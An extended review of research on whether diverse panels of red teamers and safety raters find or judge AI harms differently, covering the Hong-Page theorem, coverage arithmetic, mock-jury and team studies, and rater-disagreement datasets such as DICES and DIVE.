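Grim and colleagues accept that the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but they regard the simulation as the main evidence and the theorem as a supplement. Thompson also reproduced the simulation's result, but she explained it differently. Computer scientists have known for decades that adding randomness can improve a search, and she thought this, rather than diversity, was why the random team succeeded.

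To test this, she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, when they should have beaten the random teams if diversity were the cause.

Thompson's test depends on an odd way of measuring diversity. Hong and Page compared two problem solvers position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they use the same three steps. A team can get a perfect score on this measure and still have few different steps to try. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these did significantly better than random teams. This is a good answer to Thompson, because the better teams were not random. The result also matters for recruiting testers, because a panel may be diverse by an easily computed measure, such as the number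 of countries its members come from, and still search in the same few places.

Thompson also objected to the word "diversity", because the same measure could just as well represent hostility between problem solvers, and the simulation would then seem to support hiring people who hate each other. Grim and colleagues reply that critics could make this complaint about almost any computer model in the social sciences. That is true, but the evidence about people is still missing.

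Later papers have been no less critical. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) drops the clones and the random selection, and derives a rival theorem in which ability outweighs diversity. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does. These criticisms leave only the modest claim that the best team doesn't always consist of the best individuals.

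### When expertise wins

Grim and colleagues worried instead that the simulation's top scorers aren't really experts. An expert at judging the fuel efficiency of cars should do well with next year's models as well as this year's. But on a random circle, the value of one point is unrelated to the values of its neighbours, so a problem solver that does well on one circle is just lucky and does no better than others on the next.

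Grim and colleagues therefore made the circles smoother. They gave random values to only some of the points, for example every fifth point on average, and joined these points with straight lines. Good solutions then tend to be close to other good solutions, so a problem solver can make progress by climbing. On these circles, the same kinds of problem solver consistently do well. Nearly all of them use a step length of 1, which lets them walk uphill without overshooting. As the circles get smoother, most also use 12, which lets them jump across a valley.

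Once the average gap between random points was more than about four, the team of top scorers consistently did better than the random team, but only by a tiny margin. With an average gap of six, the top scorers' team scored about half a percent higher.

Several other changes to the model restored the random team's advantage:

- A wider range of possible step lengths helped the random team. As a rough rule, it did better once the longest step was at least three times the average gap.
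- Larger teams favoured random members, while smaller teams favoured top scorers.
- The random team also gained when members searched at the same time and all continued from the best point that anyone had found, instead of taking turns.

Teams that combined top scorers with random members often did better than either kind alone.

Whether this applies to red teaming depends on how far a tester's skill carries over from one problem to the next. Some of it presumably does, since a trick that works on one AI model may well work on another, which is a reason to keep the best testers. But testers could try an enormous number of things, which favours variety. Nobody has measured how much each of these matters in red teaming, so a developer can't use the theoretical model to decide which kind of panel is better. A mixture of skilled attackers and people with unusual knowledge seems the safest guess,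 because it doesn't depend on knowing which matters more.

### How differing blind spots raise coverage

Hong and Page's teams look for one best solution, but a red team looks for as many different harms as it can find. It is therefore simpler to work directly with coverage, the set of harms that at least one member finds.

Let pᵢₕ be the probability that tester i finds a harm h. If the testers search independently, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

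1 − (1 − p₁ₕ)(1 − p₂ₕ)…(1 − pₙₕ)

The average of this figure over all of the system's harms is the panel's expected coverage.

Suppose a system has equal numbers of two types of harm, X and Y. Four testers each find any given X harm with probability 0.5 and any given Y harm with probability 0.05. Together they find about 94% of the X harms (1 − 0.5⁴) but only about 19% of the Y harms (1 − 0.95⁴). Now suppose testers with the reverse strengths replace some of them. The new testers are no better overall, since each tester of either kind finds 27.5% of all the harms.

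| Panel | X harms found | Y harms found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four testers strong on X | 94% | 19% | 56% |
| Three strong on X, one strong on Y | 88% | 57% | 73% |
| Two strong on X, two strong on Y | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The gain comes from diminishing returns. The fourth tester who is strong on X mostly finds harms that the other three have already found, while the first who is strong on Y finds many that the others would miss. If the developer hired only people strong on X, it would need about 29 to find 77% of the Y harms.

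However, the evenly mixed panel misses 23% of the X harms, compared with 6% for the original four testers. If X harms make up more than about 78% of all harms, the original four find more in total. A developer may still prefer the mixed panel if the Y harms are more serious, but it should then say that it is accepting more missed X harms.

The gain nearly disappears if the testers' blind spots are mild, because the testers then differ little in what they overlook, even if they differ in many other ways. Suppose each tester finds harms of their weaker type with probability 0.45 instead of 0.05. The uniform panel then finds 94% of the X harms and 91% of the Y harms, while the evenly mixed panel finds 92% of each, so both average about 92%.

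But if the blind spots are severe, even much weaker testers can improve the panel. Suppose the two newcomers each find only 20% of the Y harms and 5% of the X harms. Each then finds 12.5% of all harms, less than half as many as the people they replace. But the panel now finds 77% of the X harms and 42% of the Y harms, an average of 60%, up from 56%. Unlike the Hong-Page theorem, this example requires no clones, and it shows more clearly how diversity can make up for a lack of ability.

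These calculations don't depend on demographics. The two kinds of tester could be Nigerians and Americans, or programmers and nurses. Mixing nationalities will help a great deal if testers' chances of finding a given harm differ by nationality as much as 0.5 and 0.05, but not if they differ only as much as 0.5 and 0.45. The calculations also assume that testers find harms independently. In practice, people with the same training will often miss the same harms, so a uniform panel will find fewer than the formula predicts. The same applies to a mixed panel whose members were all trained at the same workshop.

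The formula also leaves out harms that nobody would find alone. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to what he calls superadditivity, which roughly means that tools can do more in combination than separately. In the relay, one problem solver can bring another to a point from which the second can reach a solution that neither would have found from the start. *A feeling for the algorithm* uses the term "emergent expertise" for a similar gain among people with different kinds of expertise who work on AI. For example, one tester might know how to get a model to play a character, and another might know an insult that only people from her region would recognise. Each might need the other's help to get the model to use the insult. Testers who work separately lose this advantage.

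### Trust and conformity

People who work together also influence one another. They may trust people like themselves too readily, or keep quiet to avoid annoying them. Hong and Page's model leaves out both effects, but philosophers have since built simulations that include them. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) draws on this work.

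In one such simulation, the members of a group repeatedly choose between two options, such as two drugs, without knowing which works better. Each member always chooses the drug that currently looks better and tells the others how it turned out. A member's estimate of a drug's success rate starts at α/(α + β), where α and β are random numbers. After s successes in n trials, the estimate becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). If α and β are both 1, the estimate starts at 50%, and seven successes in ten trials raise it to 8/12, or 67%. The better drug can, by chance, fail unusually often early on. Everyone then hears about the failures and switches to the other drug, so nobody uses the better one long enough to find out that it is better.

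The members belong to two social groups with the same abilities. They give full weight to results from their own group, but multiply results from the other group by a number w between 0 and 1. When everyone communicated with everyone else, members did worst if the two groups had almost no trust in each other, better if they had complete trust, and best in between. A little distrust stopped misleading early results from persuading everyone at once. The benefit was greatest when the two groups were about the same size. It was slight at best when each member heard from only a few others, because misleading results already spread slowly.

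Another simulation added pressure to conform. Members cared partly about whether a drug worked and partly about how many people in their own social group had chosen it. In a uniform group of ten, this pressure comes from all ten people, compared with only five in a group split evenly between two kinds of members. When members cared only slightly about fitting in, mixed groups chose the better drug more often than uniform ones, because dissenters were freer to try it and everybody learned from the results. When members cared more about fitting in, mixed groups tended to split into two camps and did worse than uniform ones.

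The members of the mixed groups had no special knowledge or methods, so demographic diversity could in principle help even where it brings no cognitive diversity. But the modellers assumed the lower trust and weaker conformity, and only experiments on real groups can show whether people behave this way. The simulations also measured whether a group settled on the right answer, not how many different things it discovered, so they are more relevant to a panel that must agree on whether a model is safe than to red teamers who search on their own. A red team whose members talk to each other might be an exception, since they could all conclude too early that some topic is harmless and stop testing it.

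More complex models have produced more mixed results. Fazelpour and Rubin (2022), in *Diversity and homophily in social networks*, found that the effect of homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, on a group's performance depends on the kind of similarity and the group's goal. *Talk Less to Strangers* (2024) describes a model in which homophily improves a diverse team's decisions. Members who talk mostly to people like themselves take longer to agree with the rest, which gives important information time to come out. It would be rash to decide which testers on a panel should talk to each other based on any of these models.

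### Using disagreement in AI evaluation

Fazelpour and Fleisher worry that AI developers throw away useful disagreement, for example by keeping only the majority's answer when raters disagree. They give four reasons why disagreement can improve what a group knows.

One reason a mixed panel might find more than its best members is that people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and make different mistakes. They may also share more of what they know, because they don't assume others already know it. Another reason comes from standpoint theory. Since belonging to a group isn't enough to give someone a standpoint, Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, advocacy groups and other people who have thought hard about the group's situation.

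Open disagreement also makes people argue better. Someone who denies a claim has to give a reason, and each side looks for evidence the other would have overlooked. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which groups whose members disagreed did better on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Finally, disagreement is evidence about how far to trust your own judgement, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. If a trusted colleague is much less confident than you that a hate-speech detector works, you should probably become less confident too, even before you hear why.

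Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement between evaluators can matter even when a question has a right answer. Developers often assume it matters only when there isn't one, as with matters of taste. Whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon is a question of fact, but testers need to know about biology, the model and the people who might misuse it, and few know about all three. Fazelpour and Fleisher also imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets, unknown to her colleagues, that someone could combine with the model's output. If they all work separately and the majority decides, her finding will look like a mistake.

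Suppose the developer in the coverage example applied such a rule and counted a harm only if at least three of the four testers found it independently. The four testers who are strong on X would then list 31% of the X harms and almost none of the Y harms. The evenly mixed panel would list fewer than 3% of either type, although its members together would find 77% of both. A developer who recruits a mixed panel and then requires a majority may therefore list fewer harms than before.

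Accepting every report would avoid this, but it would also let in every false alarm, and the coverage formula doesn't count false alarms. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest asking evaluators to explain their judgements and respond to each other's reasons. In their privacy example, the evaluator's colleagues would probably have agreed with her once she mentioned the other datasets. They also want developers to record individual answers and how they chose the evaluators, so that people who later use the results can see where the panel disagreed.

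They admit that all this takes time and can cause friction, and they suggest limiting who talks to whom or having evaluators exchange written reasons without a full discussion. They offer a philosophical framework and did not test whether panels run this way find more harms. Some of their reasons seem to conflict, since people need contact to argue but are less likely to conform when they work alone. Testers could get some of both advantages by searching separately first and then discussing what they found.

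## What happens when real groups are made more diverse?

Simulated groups follow rules set by their programmers, so evidence about real people has to come from experiments and workplaces. Little of that evidence involves testing AI. The closest parallels are studies of groups that have to notice facts, avoid mistakes or make something together.

### Mixed and all-White juries

*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) describes an experiment with 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Fourteen were all White, and fifteen had four White and two Black members. Most participants had come to the county courthouse for jury duty, and the rest had answered newspaper advertisements. They watched a 30-minute video summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexually assaulting White victims, and had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. Sommers put two Black jurors on each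 mixed jury because a person without allies may keep quiet, as a lone woman on a testing panel also might.

Coders had listed 46 facts from the video. On average, the mixed juries discussed 30.5 of them (about 66%) and the all-White juries discussed 25.9 (about 56%). The mixed juries also made fewer factual errors, 4.1 compared with 7.3, although they talked for about 12 minutes longer. Based on the published means and standard deviations, these differences are about 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 29 juries. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in facts discussed runs from 0.4 to 8.7.

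One might guess that the Black jurors mentioned facts that the White jurors had overlooked. The averages per juror suggest otherwise:

| Average per juror | White, all-White jury | White, mixed jury | Black, mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case facts raised | 4.32 | 5.27 | 4.70 |
| Factual errors | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Missing evidence mentioned | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Race-related topics raised | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

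If the White members of mixed juries had raised facts at the same rate as those on all-White juries, the mixed juries would have discussed about 26.7 facts, less than one above the all-White juries' figure. The White jurors therefore account for more than four-fifths of the difference in facts and, by the same arithmetic, about three-fifths of the difference in errors. Jurors got credit for a fact only if they mentioned it first, so these figures measure who spoke up, and other jurors may have noticed the same things.

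White jurors' opinions also differed by type of jury before anyone had discussed the case. In a private vote, 34% of those on mixed juries thought the defendant guilty, compared with 51% of those on all-White juries. They had seen the other jurors but hadn't heard their opinions. Sommers suspects that the presence of Black jurors reminded White jurors to guard against prejudice and so made them think more carefully. But he didn't measure their motives, and they may just have wanted the others' approval.

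Sommers describes other experiments with similar results. In one, White students discussed child labour or capital punishment in groups, some of which included a Black person working with the experimenters. Students from those groups later wrote essays with more complex reasoning than students from all-White groups did. Sommers also cites Phillips, Mannix and colleagues (2004) as evidence that diverse groups share more information. But in a brainstorming experiment, White participants enjoyed themselves more in all-White groups, even though the mixed groups had more creative and workable ideas.

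Black jurors did raise the most race-related topics per person, as standpoint theory predicts. The mixed juries were also more willing to discuss racism. It came up in five all-White juries, and each time somebody objected that it wasn't relevant. Only two of the nine mixed juries where it came up had an objection. A tester on a mixed panel might therefore find it easier to report something she worries her colleagues will dismiss.

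The experiment is weaker evidence about harm discovery than about careful discussion. Every juror had watched the same video, and the researchers already knew which facts it contained. The closest the jurors came to discovery was noticing that the trial lacked certain evidence, such as fingerprints. The mixed juries mentioned 1.9 such gaps on average and the all-White juries 1.1, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

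Sommers also thinks White jurors would be unlikely to worry about prejudice if the defendant were White. A mixed panel testing whether a model insults Black people might benefit as the juries did, but one testing whether it writes malicious code probably wouldn't. The study included no all-Black juries, so it can't show whether the advantage came from the mixture or from having Black jurors. Carlton Fields' *Rating the Performance of Diverse Juries*, a later interview with Sommers, still calls the study one of few on the topic, so conclusions about diverse juries depend heavily on one trial and one county.

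### Averages across many teams

A single experiment may have unusually favourable conditions, so it helps to look at meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Researchers who study teams usually separate demographic diversity from job-related diversity, meaning differences in occupation, education or work experience. A nurse and a programmer of the same age, gender and ethnicity would give a team only job-related diversity.

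Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) conducted *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, a large meta-analysis of research from many disciplines, countries and languages. It was a registered report, meaning a journal approved the plan before the results were known. They observe that earlier meta-analyses had found only weak average effects, despite good theoretical arguments and some promising individual studies. Many of those meta-analyses hadn't separated situations where diversity should help from those where it is more likely to do harm. According to Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive*, the new results contradict both the claim that diversity always improves performance and the claim that it is inherently harmful.

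If the correlation between diversity and performance were 0.1, differences in diversity would account for only 1% of the variation in performance. If two teams were picked at random, the more diverse one would perform better about 53% of the time.

One explanation for weak averages is that diversity has two opposite effects. People with different backgrounds may exchange more information and examine it more thoroughly (information elaboration), but they may also divide their colleagues into "us" and "them" (social categorisation). Traylor, Dinh and colleagues examined both effects in a meta-analysis of 406 effects from 38,304 teams, and found more social categorisation in more demographically diverse teams. *Synergy from diversity* (2020), a review written for managers, criticises the common belief that a company only has to recruit a diverse workforce to benefit from it, and argues that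 getting the benefits takes effort.

Team performance is also hard to measure. Summarizing Wallrich and colleagues' findings, Harrington's *Team diversity and performance* reports that subjective ratings of teams, such as managers' opinions, differed from objective measures such as sales. A developer should therefore be wary of a manager's impression that a mixed red team did well or badly. The summary also reports that the effect of diversity depended little on how long a team had worked together, which is surprising if familiarity is supposed to overcome the divisions.

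Popular statistics can also mislead when they rest on the wrong comparison. Persuasion cites a claim that certain diverse teams made better decisions 87% of the time. The original study compared those teams with individuals, so it doesn't show whether they did better than uniform teams.

The meta-analyses are a good reason not to expect a mixed team to do better at everything, but they are a poor guide to the range of harms a team will find, because job performance is usually measured in other ways. A mixed sales team could sell exactly as much as a uniform one and still notice different problems with the product.

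### Programmers who make the same mistakes

Many AI testers never learn who else is on the panel, so its diversity can't affect them the way it seems to have affected the White jurors. In those cases, diversity can help only if people from different groups already make different mistakes when working alone.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, looked for this among about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were attending a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. The group was 71% male, 52% East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and only about 5% Black or Latino, so the experiment can provide more evidence about gender than about some ethnic groups.

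Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from biographical details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. Those people had taken a standardised test, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare each prediction with the person's actual score. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

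The engineers worked under four randomly assigned conditions:

- One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people.
- Another received data without this problem.
- A third received the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for such samples.

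The data was the main cause of biased predictions. There was no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers or those who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially if they were of the same gender. If one man's program overestimated somebody's score, another man's was more likely to do the same. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men.

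The reason is simple statistics. Suppose two engineers' errors have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging halves the variance if the correlation ρ is 0 and reduces it by 20% if ρ is 0.6. If ρ is 1, the second engineer adds nothing. These values are illustrative, because Cowgill and colleagues' published summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

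A red team pools its findings instead of averaging them, but correlated mistakes hurt it in a similar way. Suppose two testers each miss half of a system's harms. If their misses are independent, they will both miss the same 25% of harms and together find 75%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, they will both miss the same 35% (0.5² + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) and together find 65%.

Cowgill and colleagues' findings fit the argument for mixed panels well, because that argument does not depend on women or minorities being less biased as individuals. VentureBeat obscured this point with the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, but its article explains that individuals were about equally biased whatever their race or gender.

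Averaging also can't remove a bias that every program shares. If every engineer's program underestimates women's scores by five points, so will the average, however mixed the team. Better data reduced shared bias, partly because engineers with good data worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder about bias made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic. The technical guide did reduce bias for engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it.

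Predicting test scores is very different from red teaming. The engineers knew what to predict, every prediction had a correct answer, and nobody had to think of a question that the researchers hadn't asked. The experiment supports the idea that men and women can make different mistakes on a technical task, but it can't show that they would think of different ways to make a chatbot misbehave.

### Similar backgrounds, different perspectives

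Hong and Page's simulated teams did better when their members searched in different ways. Cao, Pan and Evans (2025), in *Subjective Perspectives within Learned Representations Predict High-Impact Innovation*, found something similar in records of real collaborations, but one kind of diversity was associated with worse results. They studied about 20.4 million scientific papers, 2.8 million patents, 10,181 startups, 29,797 films and 5.1 million Wikipedia pages.

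Cao and colleagues first mapped ideas with a computer program that learned from large collections of text which words appear in similar contexts. The program gave each word a position, with related words close together. A person's position is the average position of the words that describe their earlier work, generally from the previous five years. The work a team is producing also has a position.

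Background diversity is the average angle between the team members' positions, so it measures how much their earlier work differs. Perspective diversity compares the directions from each member's position to what they are making together. For example, two walkers who set out from villages two kilometres apart arrive from opposite directions if they meet halfway, but may arrive from almost the same direction if they meet at a town fifty kilometres away. The distance between their villages represents background diversity, and the difference between their directions of approach represents perspective diversity.

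In all five fields, teams with more perspective diversity did better and teams with more background diversity did worse. The two kinds of diversity tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.64, but the pattern held after Cao and colleagues controlled for differences such as year and team size. They found the same pattern when an annual Wikipedia campaign about Central and Eastern Europe brought in editors from outside the usual circles. The result is therefore less likely to reflect only how successful people choose their collaborators, though the new editors still chose to take part.

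Statements about who did what on 89,575 papers suggest a possible reason. Scientists who added a new perspective to a team were more likely to generate ideas or draft the paper, while those who added only a different background were more likely to do marginal work such as editing. Successful teams also used more of the knowledge their members shared, and worked less often in areas new to all of them.

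None of this measures demographic diversity. By this definition, two chemists who have published on the same subjects have the same background, even if one is a young woman from Accra and the other is an old man from Boston. The negative result for background diversity and the positive result for perspective diversity are therefore not evidence for or against recruiting testers of different nationalities.

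The study's outcomes also differ from harm discovery. Cao and colleagues measured success by citations for papers and patents, funding for startups, ratings and awards for films, and an automated quality score for Wikipedia pages. Teams do well on these measures by finishing a product that other people value. A red teamer who finds one serious fault has succeeded, even if her report is badly written and her other fifty attempts failed. A red team may even benefit from exploring areas that none of its members know, which successful teams in this study tended to avoid.

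A developer would find these measures hard to use for recruitment anyway. The same two people can have high perspective diversity on one project and low perspective diversity on another, so a recruiter would need to know in advance roughly what the testing would find. Cao and colleagues also included only teams with at least two members who had recent work on record. The measures therefore couldn't place a blind person who could explain what was wrong with a picture of a blindfolded man but had never published anything.

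### What AI developers say about their own teams

*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on accounts collected in June and July 2024 from 25 people on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. One project translated sign language, another used facial recognition for a cosmetics company, a third built predictive models for an oil and gas company, and the fourth explored the use of language models in education. Sixteen participants were men, eight were women and one was non-binary. Twenty were White, four were mixed-race and one was Black. Two had disabilities.

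From the interviews, de Souza Santos and colleagues identified six roles for diversity. Participants thought it helped teams to identify bias, feel empathy for users, address systemic discrimination, make fairer decisions and combine different kinds of expertise. They also described it as a general safeguard against bias.

The specific examples are more informative than these categories. One participant said that a deaf colleague had made the team reconsider how people would interact with the system, after it had treated accessibility as a side issue. Another said that the team had added people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, to a dataset that had left them out. Interviews can show how a colleague's experience led to a particular change, which a table of team compositions and error rates could not. They can also suggest questions to test in experiments, such as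 whether the benefit depends on having somebody with first-hand experience of the product's subject.

Other statements were predictions. One participant said that an all-White team might have nobody sensitive enough to notice racial bias. That may be true, but the participant was imagining the team, and counting how many people share this belief wouldn't show whether it is correct.

The participants may also have had reasons to be positive. They weren't anonymous to the interviewers, the company had agreed to let them discuss their projects, and the interviews were about reducing bias, which hardly anyone opposes. None reported conflict arising from diversity, although other studies of software teams have found it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given socially acceptable answers. The paper also reports less than five hours of recordings, although interviews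 lasting 23 to 42 minutes should have produced more than eight, even without the three people who answered in writing.

The more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what would have happened without the diverse members. The sign-language team might have learned the same things by consulting deaf users, or it might have released a system that deaf people couldn't use. To find out, researchers would have to give the same project to a similar team with no deaf member and compare the faults each team found.

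## Do raters from different groups judge the same output differently?

Groups are easier to compare on rating tasks, because any number of people can judge the same output. Several research teams have collected dozens of judgements of each chatbot reply or generated picture and recorded the raters' demographics. They find that demographic groups differ on average. The differences are small compared with those between individuals in the same group, but they can still change whether a borderline output passes.

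These studies are about harm judgement only, and many of the outputs were ones that somebody else had already called harmful.

### Many judgements of each conversation

Much of this work uses DICES, a 2023 dataset of conversations, up to five turns long, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters in the United States and India answered at least 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "unsafe" answer made a rater's overall verdict unsafe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed the verdicts of 252 raters on 1,340 conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people.

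Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. They picked the conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

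Working out what is typical is harder than comparing percentages. The dataset has about 100,000 verdicts, but they come from only 252 people. If one Latina rater is unusually strict, her hundreds of verdicts will make Latinas in general look strict. Multilevel models deal with this by giving every rater and every conversation a term of their own. In simplified form, the verdict of rater i on conversation j is

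yᵢⱼ = α + aᵢ + cⱼ + βxᵢ + ε

Here α is the overall average, aᵢ is how strict rater i is, cⱼ is how harmful conversation j seems to people in general, xᵢ records the rater's demographic groups, and ε is what is left over. A difference counts toward the group effect β only if it appears across many raters, beyond their individual strictness. Homan and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect and so shows how uncertain the estimates for small groups are.

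With other factors held constant, neither ethnicity nor gender alone made a clear difference, and ethnicity mattered mainly in combination with other factors. South Asian women were less likely than White men or White women to rate a conversation "safe", while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate one "unsafe". Grouping these raters together as "Asian women" would have hidden both results.

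Differences between racial groups also varied with the severity of the conversations, some of which experts had graded from benign to extreme. From the benign end of the scale to the extreme end, Indigenous raters' chance of saying "unsafe" rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% to 53%, while White raters' chance rose by 11 points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, and the category covered peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans. The paper also emphasizes a finding that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so there may be no difference.

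The paper's results for age are unusable because they contradict each other. One passage links greater age to fewer "safe" verdicts, and another to fewer "unsafe" ones. Homan and colleagues also acknowledge that their models with combined effects predicted verdicts about as well as the simpler ones. DICES therefore gives a reason to examine combinations of attributes, but weaker evidence that any particular combination matters.

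### Agreement within groups and between them

Two groups can differ in their average ratings even if the members of each group don't share a point of view. Women might give higher harm scores than men on average and still disagree with one another about nearly every picture. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore compared how much members of a group agree with one another and how much they agree with everyone else.

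They measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The group association index divides agreement between pairs of raters in the same group by agreement between members of that group and outsiders. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders.

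Suppose raters judge 20 pictures and each flags half of them. Two such raters would disagree on ten pictures by chance. If two women disagree on six on average, agreement among women is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. If a woman and a man disagree on seven on average, agreement between the groups is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. The index is 0.4/0.3, or 1.33. One extra disagreement in 20 pictures produces this seemingly large effect because, when people agree little to begin with, a small change in disagreement changes the ratio a lot.

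Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the index to the 350 DICES conversations that all 104 American raters had judged. Age and gender made no significant difference by themselves. White men had the highest index of any group, at 1.26, mainly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had the lowest, at 0.54, which means that they agreed less with one another than with everyone else, so one Asian woman's ratings would have been a poor guide to the others'.

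Prabhakaran and colleagues checked these figures by repeatedly shuffling the demographic labels among the raters and recalculating the index for the resulting random groups, which were the same sizes as the real ones. If random groups often produce an index as extreme as the real group's, demographics probably don't explain it. Only the index for White men remained significant after correction for the number of groups tested.

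The same method gave different results for D3, a collection of social media posts that more than 4,300 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. The index was 1.36 for raters from sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North Americans, but 1.00 for raters from China's cultural region. The attributes to recruit raters by may therefore differ from one rating task to another.

### Harmful pictures and 30 groups of raters

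DIVE extends this approach to pictures, and its raters were much more evenly balanced. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, combined two genders, three generations and five ethnicities to make 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. Their main analysis covers 637 raters. All of them lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education, so the pool was less varied than the number of groups suggests. Some categories were also very broad; "East Asian", for instance, included people from the Middle East.

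The raters judged 1,000 pictures, each shown with the prompt that had produced it, from the online challenge Adversarial Nibbler. The pictures included 450 that might show bias, 300 that might be sexually explicit and 250 that might be violent. Each person rated about 50, so each picture received about 32 ratings. Raters gave two scores from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), one for how harmful they found the picture themselves and one for how harmful they thought others would find it. The averages were low:

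| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

For pictures on the same topic, a woman's score on the personal question exceeded a man's with probability 0.55, and a Black rater's exceeded a White rater's with probability 0.57. A value of 0.5 means no difference, because this kind of statistic normally counts ties as half. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues compared raters who were alike in their other demographic attributes, so the gender gap doesn't come from a difference in age or ethnicity. The gap between the youngest and oldest generations was also statistically significant, but at 0.503 it has no practical importance.

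Both of the larger gaps shrank when raters judged harm to others, from 0.55 to 0.52 for gender and from 0.57 to 0.53 for ethnicity. Everyone gave higher scores on this question, but men raised theirs by 0.39 on average and women by 0.25, while White raters raised theirs by 0.38 and Black raters by 0.15. Many men and White raters apparently realised that other people would object to pictures that didn't trouble them. The developer's wording of the question therefore partly determines how much a panel's make-up affects its scores.

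Agreement was low in every group, and was 0.24 across all raters. Black raters born since the late 1990s had the highest group association index, 1.38, but their agreement with one another was still only 0.33, compared with 0.24 with raters outside the group. Women as a whole gave higher scores than men, but their index was 1.04, meaning they agreed with one another hardly more than they agreed with men.

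The raters' comments suggest some reasons for this. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments and found that people often reacted to distorted faces, poor image quality or a mismatch between the prompt and the picture. When one prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, some raters saw a man covered in blood, while another pointed out that the description said it was paint. Such disagreements may have nothing to do with the raters' age, gender or ethnicity. An earlier report on the same data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), compared comments by Black, East Asian and White women. It found that the three groups raised similar concerns, though White women mentioned a wider range of stereotypes.

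Five raters trained in safety policy had checked each picture for Adversarial Nibbler, and they had judged safe many pictures in the bias category that DIVE's raters considered harmful. This is weak evidence about demographics, because nobody recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, and their training could explain the difference. In the DICES conversations, by contrast, the experts leaned more towards "unsafe" than the other raters did, according to the 2024 report.

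### What one group flags and the rest pass

Developers usually act on a pooled verdict and not on individual scores. They often collect three to five ratings of each output and average them. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues simulated this procedure to see how often the verdict would depend on which group did the rating:

1. They chose a group, such as South Asian raters, and put all the other raters in a second pool.
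2. For each picture, they drew five ratings at random from each of the two and averaged them. An average above a cut-off counted as a flag.
3. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pictures that one pool flagged and the other passed in at least half of the repetitions.

In the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 pictures that everyone else passed, or 5% to 6% of the 450. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. In each of the three categories, women flagged 9 to 14 pictures that men passed, and men flagged few that women passed. If these figures are right, a developer who used only White raters, or only men, would release some outputs that a different panel would have stopped.

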